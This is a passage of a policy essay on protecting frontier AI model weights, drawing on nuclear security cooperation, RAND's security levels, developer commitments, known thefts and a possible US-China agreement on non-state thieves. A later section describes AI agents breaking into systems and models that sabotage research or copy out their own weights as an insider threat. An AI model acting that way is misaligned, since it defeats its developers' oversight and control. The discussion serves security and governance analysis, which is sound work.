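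But the Chinese case also makes it hard to treat the working relationship between experts as a separate cause. That relationship stayed limited largely because officials in Washington, fearing espionage and proliferation, restricted it. Those fears are the kind of political and security concerns that Ding's explanation is meant to go beyond. The Energy Department had also refused to provide PALs in 1982, before scientists could find out whether they could discuss them safely. The lack of trust between experts may have been a way that politics shaped the result, more than an independent cause of it.

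Russia and China differed in other ways too. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so American scientists could treat the Russians as equals who had little to learn from them about making better bombs, while the Chinese had more to learn. Russia in the 1990s was also poor, and its material was in obvious danger of theft. Any of these differences could explain why the United States helped Russia and not China, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

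The security upgrades at Russian bases suggest that the sensitivity of a site matters as much as the complexity of the equipment. Fences and cameras are simple, so on Ding's account they should have been easy to share, and they were. But installing them well required access to secret sites, and gaining it took years of work by people the Russian navy trusted. Pakistan, which did not allow such access, received helicopters and goggles.

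A good working relationship is not enough to keep cooperation going either. American and Russian experts had worked well together for two decades by 2014, but they could not save their programmes. The Trilateral Initiative produced a promising technical solution that neither government chose to use. Ding's explanation is more convincing about what makes complex help possible once governments want it than about when they will want it or for how long.

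### Whether anyone helped a rival keep out spies

No state in these cases set out to help a rival guard against another state's spies. PALs were meant to prevent unauthorised use. The American upgrades in Russia were meant to stop terrorist attacks and theft, including theft by insiders. The help to Pakistan reflected fears about extremists and disloyal staff, and the work with China focused on protecting and accounting for material. The records of these programmes show no sign of help against spies, though secret help might never have become public.

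The most likely reason is that the United States was itself spying on Russia. If American experts had taught Russia how to catch foreign agents, they would have made the Central Intelligence Agency's work harder and perhaps revealed how its agents operated. Russia would have had little reason to trust the advice anyway. Both governments wanted to keep terrorists away from Russian plutonium, but each also wanted to know as much as possible about the other's arsenal.

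The visits to China show how closely help and intelligence gathering could be linked. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of a test. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 were associated with foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew which of their guests were actually weapons scientists. China in turn hoped to learn how American laboratories worked. The Cox committee was therefore right that such exchanges could serve intelligence purposes, but they did so for both countries, and China seems to have accepted American intelligence gathering as part of the arrangement.

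The recipients also took precautions against their helpers. Russia closed its most sensitive plants to the people paying for its security fences. Pakistan hid its weapons from the United States, partly because it feared that American forces might one day try to seize or disable them.

Some of the assistance would still have made a foreign spy's work harder. An accurate inventory makes it as easy to catch an employee who takes plutonium for a foreign government as one who takes it to sell. A PAL makes a captured warhead much less useful to an army as well as to a terrorist. But this protection was a by-product, and it covered only physical objects. It would not have stopped someone from photographing a design, the kind of theft most like copying a model's weights.

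The information barrier came closest to an exception. American and Russian scientists worked together on an instrument that would protect each country's warhead secrets from the other and from the IAEA. But it protected them only during an inspection that the owner had agreed to, and only from an inspector who used the instrument he was given. A foreign intelligence service would have looked for another way to get the secrets, and neither government offered to help the other guard against that.

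## Who threatens frontier model weights, and what stopping a state would take

The nuclear agreements could leave out foreign spies with little harm. Leaving them out of an agreement on model weights would do more harm if foreign intelligence services are the most dangerous thieves of weights, as most specialists assume. There is good evidence that states are the most capable thieves, but weaker evidence that they are also the most likely.

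### RAND's five classes of attacker

The best-known ranking of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that drew on interviews with about 30 specialists, including government officials and security staff at AI companies. The report divides attacks into five classes by skill and resources, and matches each class with a security level that should stop it.

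| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; automated attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals; skilled groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
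| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Attacks that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most |

Each class describes a single operation rather than an organisation. A government with little interest in a company might attack it no harder than a criminal gang would, but its best effort would belong in the top class. RAND defines the classes by resources, and its labels are only illustrations. A design basis threat similarly describes an attacker's abilities but not who sent him.

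RAND described an SL3 attack as the work of about ten experienced professionals with $1 million, and an SL4 attack as the work of about 100 people with $10 million. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the top class, SL5, as the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The term "hostile states" therefore covers both SL4 and SL5 attacks, whose budgets differ by a factor of about 100.

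RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for SL4. It defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely" stop the attacks in its class, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks in its class.

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Probably only states could manage eight of them, according to the report's main text, or about a dozen, according to its summary. Either way, most of the routes are open to attackers without state backing. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. States also have large stocks of zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) and methods that outsiders may not discover for years.

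### What the higher levels require

At SL3, a company keeps the weights on dedicated machines in a few central places. Staff can work with the model only through software that makes copying the weights difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company monitors employees for unusual behaviour, pays an elite outside team to try to break in, and maintains two independent layers of defence in case one fails. Much of this is demanding but familiar to organisations with valuable secrets.

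A company at SL4 assumes that attackers can defeat ordinary software, so it moves its most important protections into hardware. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area where it does the calculations. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and employs people who can find zero-days. The number of independent layers rises to four.

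Another SL4 measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. An intruder could copy two terabytes of weights in 200 seconds over a connection that carries ten gigabytes a second. If the only cable out of the room carries one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, even if the intruder controls every computer inside. Text is so compact that this cable could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of answers a second. Someone would still have to monitor the traffic, because a patient thief could compress the weights or hide them among the answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm that work.

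SL5 changes how the company operates. Except for copies serving customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room alone. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. Protection has eight independent layers and matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. If the system breaks down, staff may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if this prolongs the outage.

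RAND doesn't present these lists as a formal standard, and its experts agreed less about them as the security levels rose. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. Such wide disagreement would make it hard to base a treaty obligation on the lists.

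### How long SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought that within about a year companies could take most of the urgent first steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. It suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take, for example, five years (until 2029), and doubted that anyone would develop them without prompting.

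Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to prompt that work. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions, but says that being listed does not imply endorsement.

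The first version, dated March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and within a larger isolated network. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there. Anything too large for the enclave's deliberately slow connection would have to be carried out on an encrypted drive. The draft acknowledges that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

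Chips are another problem because, according to the draft, some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer around them, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Companies that want better protected chips must influence the design years before the chips go on sale.

A network without outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet. According to the draft, SL5 is therefore mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, because such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. For a company that still depends on customers, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a building designed for running finished models. It would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical components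 worked as intended. These measures would limit the building's connections and make its software hard for operators to change.

Even with good hardware, a company has to decide whom to let into the building. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting, with the strictest checks for people allowed near the weights unescorted. They call this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, and they are not sure it is enough. A company may need government help or new legal powers to vet staff well enough.

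In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, argues for much more government involvement. He says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined, highly capable state. He proposes a national effort over two to three years, starting with small prototypes. The full-scale centres would be government-owned and cost tens of billions of dollars.

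The dates from RAND and the task force roughly agree, but they are not independent forecasts. The task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and its date is a target that depends on companies and governments starting early. Both estimates also assume that SL5 is possible, which some of RAND's experts doubted. A government that promised in the next few years to protect weights against the best foreign spies would be promising something that nobody has yet shown how to do.

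### What developers have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' security commitments vary. Several leading companies have promised protection only up to about the level at which serious state attacks begin.

Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers its security covered. In May 2025 it began applying its ASL-3 security standard, named after the third of its AI Safety Levels, to Claude Opus 4. The standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as broad, untargeted hacking by states. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Days before it took effect, Anthropic clarified that the standard also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state.

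This made some sense. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 mainly because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and governments already have experts for that. But the same weights could also be useful to a state for hacking or research, and the standard left out one of the likelier routes for any thief by excluding sophisticated insiders.

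Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In explaining the change, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. So the company has not committed to stopping the most capable states alone.

The risk framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in 2025 aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This focus on non-state actors is almost the same limit as in the nuclear agreements, though xAI did not negotiate it with a rival.

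Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, though Nevo points out that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. It recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could speed up or automate AI research, apparently because DeepMind was more worried about losing those models.

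Nevo criticises OpenAI for a different reason. He says its 2025 framework committed the company to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The framework does not exclude states from the attackers it covers, but an outsider cannot tell from it which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

| Developer | Policy | Attackers or level named |
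|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 standard, 2025 | Most non-state attackers and untargeted state hacking; not targeted state attacks or sophisticated insiders |
| xAI | Risk framework, 2025 | Motivated non-state actors |
| Google DeepMind | Safety framework, 2025 | SL2 for mass-casualty risks; up to SL4 for automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness framework, 2025 | No concrete benchmark, according to Nevo |

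These promises are minimums, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than it has promised. In the talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though she said nobody states this publicly. If she was right, those companies still could not reliably stop skilled criminals or their own employees from stealing weights.

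Nevo gives two reasons why companies do less to protect their models than the public might want. They bear only part of the harm if someone steals a model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. An agreement that bound every leading company would help with the second problem, whichever attackers it covered.

### What thieves have taken so far

As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counted two leaks, but neither required a break-in, and nobody has publicly tied either to a government. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

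Trade secret theft is better documented. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. During that period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese AI company and then founded another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

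Linwei Ding's case is the clearest example of theft from an AI developer for a foreign state's benefit, but it is weaker evidence of a state operation. To prove economic espionage under American law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but they need not show that the government sent him. Ding seems to have been an ambitious insider who hoped for Chinese official support. He used a simple method, pasting text from Google's files into a notes application, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them.

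Other reported thefts of AI secrets have no apparent link to a state. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum the previous year and taken details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets to a job at OpenAI.

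Better protection for weights would do only a little to stop the theft of the methods that companies use to build better models, so a company that protected its weights perfectly could still lose much of its technical lead. A person can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation or learn them from a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the approach of the 2024 report to these methods. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

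Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original but costs far less to develop. According to ThreatCluster's *Rise in AI Model Theft and Misuse by Threat Actors*, Google's threat intelligence group reported an increase in such attempts in February 2026. Google attributed them mainly to private companies and researchers, and said it had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

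In all of those exchanges, the companies received answers from Anthropic's own service without breaking into the machines that held Claude's weights, so guards and isolated networks would have made no difference. The useful defences are checks on customers and limits on how much one buyer can ask. Calling distillation "model theft" can make the theft of weights seem more common than the evidence shows.

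States have also misused models through ordinary accounts, without stealing the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to help attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts, so a state that wanted to avoid being caught would have a reason to steal a model or use one with public weights.

Official statements have mostly been more general than these cases. In October 2023 the heads of the American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security services jointly accused China of stealing intellectual property on an unprecedented scale, but they did not publicly describe any theft of frontier weights. Governments may know more than they have said, but outsiders have only public evidence from which to judge how common such theft is.

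### Whether states are the likeliest thieves

Going by public cases alone, an AI company should worry most about its own staff, its customers' staff and its competitors. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major risk, though they disagreed about much else. Ordinary criminals also have more ways in than many companies assume. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included British teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. These threats give a company at SL2 enough reason to worry, even without considering foreign intelligence services.

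But the public record is biased toward criminal theft. Criminals often demand a ransom or try to sell what they steal, so their victims tend to find out, whereas spies prefer to go unnoticed. RAND noted that advanced intruders often remain in a system for years before discovery, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

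Suppose, for illustration, that a theft of weights by criminals has an 80 percent chance of becoming public and a theft by a state has a 5 percent chance. If criminals had carried out three thefts, the chance that all three would still be secret would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. For three thefts by states, it would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not been stealing frontier weights regularly, but it is very weak evidence either way about states.

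States also have stronger reasons to steal weights and are more able to use them. Running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of specialised hardware, which a government or a large company is more likely to have than a gang. RAND pointed out that a state agency that already has the tools and access can cheaply carry out an attack that would be expensive to develop from scratch.

Specialists seem to share this concern. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would do most to improve AI security. The leaders gave their highest score for importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. This conflict matters more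 for the recommendations on testing and auditing than for deterrence, which only governments can provide. Still, the ranking reflects expert opinion about what matters, so it doesn't show how often attacks happen.

A state can steal weights through an insider. Its intelligence service can bribe an employee, threaten his family or help its own agent get a job, and RAND listed all three methods. Even after discovering the theft, the company might mistake it for an ordinary insider theft. SL3 therefore has some value against states, because its stricter controls on employees close one of their cheapest routes, but it would not stop a state that was willing to spend more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that a world in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage would need roughly this level of security, with weights safe from other thieves but still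 exposed to rival governments.

The state that most threatens a company's model weights may be the one where the company is based. RAND mostly analysed secret theft by foreign governments. It warned that companies would find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. An agreement among governments would do little to reduce that threat unless it also limited what each government could take from its own companies.

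States are probably the most capable thieves and may already be the most successful. Insiders are the most common thieves in the public record, though they are known to have taken mostly trade secrets. A company that prepared only for spies would be making a mistake, since it can reduce the risk from employees and criminals now, while SL5 is years away.

### AI agents that break in

In its 2024 classes, RAND assumed that a person or organisation was behind every attack. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made that assumption less reliable. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system carried out an entire intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and DW reported that OpenAI's models were behind it.

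An AI agent working inside an AI company can run code, read internal documents and use employees' tools, so it may already have some of the access that a foreign spy would spend years trying to get. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies out its own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against states to also work against such a model, including slow connections and strict limits on what code can run near the weights. Their design also makes AI models run research experiments in confined areas outside the weight enclaves. But the first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

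The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of such "self-attacks" fifth for cost-effectiveness. This research is fairly cheap because a company can test its own agents in a controlled setting, which it cannot do with a foreign intelligence service.

AI agents could also make human attackers more capable. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, and fears that they will adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve tools before using them. RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024 and warned that some attacks might become much easier. If a small gang can now use agents to do work that once required a large team, a defence built to RAND's 2024 SL3 list may no longer keep out the criminals RAND designed it to stop.

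AI agents also create a problem of definition. Under Resolution 1540, only an individual or entity can be a non-state actor. An agent that copies weights against its developer's instructions is not an individual, and it is doubtful whether it counts as an entity. If the agent belongs to a government laboratory, a state owns it, but nobody in that state ordered the theft. A rule based on an attacker's skills and access would avoid the problem.

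## What an agreement limited to non-state thieves of weights would achieve

China and the United States have already discussed an arrangement of this kind. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China confirmed in more general terms that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

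Bessent's protocol did not cover theft by the two governments themselves. Yet the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes. Semafor reported that even supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China. After another summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

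In November, the United States turned to nine friendly countries, but not China, for a pact against technology theft by "hostile actors" in general (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). An agreement with China probably has to be narrower, and its value depends on how much of the danger comes from thieves who work for neither government.

### The terms

The Physical Protection Convention provides a template for most of the clauses.

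| Part of the agreement | Physical Protection Convention | Version for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Theft, robbery or embezzlement of nuclear material | Unauthorised copying, possession or sale of covered weights |
| Suspects | Extradite or prosecute | Extradite or prosecute |
| Stolen goods | Help to find and return them | Help to find and delete copies, and close sites that offer them |
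| Minimum protection | Levels based on the type and quantity of material | RAND's SL3 or similar, for models above an agreed capability |
| Notices | Tell the countries concerned about a theft | Tell other parties about a theft of covered weights |
| Exclusions | Military material; certain activities of armed forces | Military models; theft by states |

The criminal clauses would add less than they seem to, because most countries already punish hacking and the theft of trade secrets. The Budapest Convention of 2001 also obliges its parties to make hacking a crime and gives them a basis for extraditing suspects. China and Russia have not joined it, so the main gain would be new duties between rival states.

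Even with those duties, a thief would seldom be tried abroad. Neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens, so each would have to prosecute them at home, probably with evidence from the company they had robbed. That evidence would include computer logs that reveal how the company's defences work, and some companies would rather let the thief go than hand them over.

SL3 is the natural minimum because RAND designed it to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. It is also demanding enough to improve security if most frontier companies are still working towards it.

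A company that discovers a theft often doesn't know who did it. If governments had to report only thefts by non-state actors, any of them could avoid reporting a theft by claiming to suspect a state. The duty to report should therefore depend on what the thief took, even if the rest of the agreement covers only non-state thieves.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He thought such a reporting channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but would last only if it protected sensitive information.

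It isn't obvious who would run this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, expertise in testing AI models and official authority often belong to different people. About nine American bodies help govern frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or negotiating with rivals about the risks.

### Writing standards with a rival

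Shared security standards are probably the easiest part to agree on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival's AI programme more than one's own.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
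- The rival could abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides built together.

They judge all four risks to be fairly low when countries write down good practice that everyone already knows. Nobody needs to reveal a secret or access another country's systems. They think rivals would find this work, and research on ways to verify claims about AI, less difficult than building shared infrastructure or testing models together.

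Bucknall and colleagues accept that each company must keep its actual defences for weights confidential. But they suggest that countries could jointly develop encryption methods suited to very large weight files, and common specifications for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that protect encryption keys. Countries already share cryptographic standards while keeping their own secure implementations.

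That precedent helps more with designing defences than with checking them. A government can test a published encryption method, but it cannot tell from the published text whether a foreign company uses the method properly. Bucknall and colleagues also propose research on letting outsiders confirm that security is adequate without seeing the weights, and cite nuclear inspections as a model. They acknowledge that inspectors in a data centre might learn what security systems it has, and that a country could build a backdoor into the checking equipment to fake compliance. As a remedy, they suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people who find flaws in it. This might catch many backdoors, though an intelligence service that found a flaw could gain more by keeping it secret than by reporting it.

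Countries could also use the drafting to favour their own companies. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have sometimes done this with telecommunications standards, but such misuse is the exception.

Foreign spies could use a shared standard to learn what minimum defences to expect. This would do little harm at SL3, since RAND has already published its lists. It would do more harm at SL5, where a rival could infer from the details which of its secret methods still work.

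### Separating civilian from military models

Civilian and military users already rely on the same AI models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to the public. Researchers linked to China's army have described a military tool built on Llama, the model family that Meta releases openly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, and that many of its military uses will not involve weapons. An army might use a model to plan maintenance or summarise reports.

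If governments copied the nuclear amendment's wording and excluded every model "used or retained for military purposes", a single defence contract could remove a company's best model from the agreement. Most of the models worth stealing might then be excluded from the start.

Governments could instead exclude only the copies held by their armed forces, but thieves could then target those copies.

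The clearest rule would exclude only models that a government owns and does not offer to the public. Some of these would be modified commercial models that kept most of the originals' abilities. A thief who could not get the commercial model would have one fewer way to get those abilities, so the agreement would indirectly give the military version some protection.

Any of these rules would still let a government withdraw a model from the agreement. If officials thought a new system could decide a war, they could buy it, classify it, or have the company finish training it in a military facility. Barnett and Scher warn that AI chips may already be housed at sensitive military sites alongside other equipment, which would make international monitoring harder. Governments would be most likely to withdraw the most capable models, leaving the agreement to protect older systems.

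Supporters could reply that a government would guard a withdrawn model better than a company could. This is plausible because governments have counterintelligence services and can vet staff more thoroughly, though the break-in at Y-12 suggests it is not certain.

A better answer is to narrow the military exclusion. Governments could exempt military models from the required security level but still make it a crime to steal them. Someone who copied a model from a defence laboratory and fled abroad would face prosecution or extradition, and the laboratory would not have to reveal its defences to a foreign inspector. Argentina made a similar proposal in the nuclear negotiations and it failed, so governments might resist this one too.

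### The case for leaving states out

So far, excluding state theft looks like a concession that governments make to reach agreement, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a reason to prefer it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want AI developers to secure weights against terrorists and insiders, but consider security against superpowers implausible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

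Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The only state with superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't, so they would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they would also have the means. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and most AI companies have lax security. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

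If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, some weakness against foreign states is useful, because a rival has less reason to panic if it can watch an AI project and knows it could stop it. They advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement that promised protection against every state could therefore be dangerous, even if companies knew how to provide it.

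Critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers can return to a saved version of a model after someone tampers with its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He thinks sabotage would delay a project, which may not be enough to deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

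He also finds the proposal's argument circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they could not tell when to carry out the threat.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money on defence and might choose less alarming methods. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that sabotage would prevent a bid for dominance.

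Wildeford and Oscar Delaney challenge the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, they argue that retaliation would be less reliable than with nuclear weapons and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would act to stop the project itself, and that fear of sabotage could deter a state even if it did not know who might carry it out.

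Barnett and Scher note that deterrence by sabotage would also need security to stay at roughly SL3. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and so be dangerously unstable. AI agents could make it harder to stop criminals while leaving projects open to state sabotage, because defences good enough to stop criminals using agents would also stop more state spies.

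Other writers think stronger defences would promote stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the systems behind AI more resilient, so that an attacker would expect to gain less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If they are right, better security against states would make conflict less likely.

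The biggest problem with using MAIM to defend a narrow agreement is that deterrence requires rivals to observe and disrupt a project, but not to copy the model. A spy can give his government a chance to respond by reporting that a project is nearly finished. If he also takes the weights, his government has the dangerous model, and terrorists have a second place to steal it from. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves include the theft of weights in their escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps between rivals.

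Developers can also make weights harder to copy without hiding everything else. A slow connection out of the data centre would delay the theft of several terabytes of weights but still let a spy send out a short progress report. The argument from deterrence therefore gives some reason to leave espionage out of an agreement, but very little reason to leave out the theft of weights.

### How much risk the agreement would remove

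Suppose that each year non-state actors have a 5 percent chance of stealing a company's weights, and states have a 20 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two risks as independent. The chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, so the total risk is 24 percent. If an agreement halved the risk from non-state actors, the chance of no theft would rise to 0.975 × 0.80, or 78 percent, and the total risk would fall only to 22 percent.

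If non-state actors instead have a 20 percent chance and states a 5 percent chance, the total risk again starts at 24 percent, but halving the non-state part reduces it to 14.5 percent. The same agreement therefore lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Public evidence is not enough to tell which case is closer to reality.

These totals treat all thefts as equally harmful, an assumption that supporters of a narrow agreement could reasonably reject. If the main fear is that terrorists will use a model to make a biological weapon, theft by a government with its own weapons scientists matters less than the chance that non-state actors get the weights. On the first set of numbers, the agreement seems to halve that chance, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

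But non-state actors could also get the weights from a state that had stolen them. Suppose a quarter of state thefts lead to such a leak. With a 20 percent chance of state theft, this route gives non-state actors a 5 percent chance of getting the weights, the same as direct theft. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. Halving the risk of direct theft reduces this only to 1 − 0.975 × 0.95, or about 7.4 percent.

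| Share of state thefts that leak onward | Yearly risk that non-state actors get the weights | After the agreement | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| A quarter | 9.75% | about 7.4% | 24% |
| Half | 14.5% | about 12.3% | 16% |

If the yearly risks in the middle row stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 40 percent without the agreement and 32 percent with it. Even if the agreement ended all direct theft by non-state actors, the yearly risk would still be 5 percent.

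Nobody has a good estimate of how often stolen weights would leak onward, but states have lost comparable secrets. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so in that case the tool passed from one state to another through a public leak.

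Weights are much larger files than hacking tools, and a government that stole them might hold them in one secure building to keep its advantage. But it would probably also want its army, intelligence agencies and favoured companies to use the model, and more copies would mean more chances for a leak.

The two exclusions would make this problem worse. A government that stole weights for its armed forces could claim that its copy was a military model and therefore exempt from the required security level. The agreement would then regulate how the original owner protected the model but not how the thief did.

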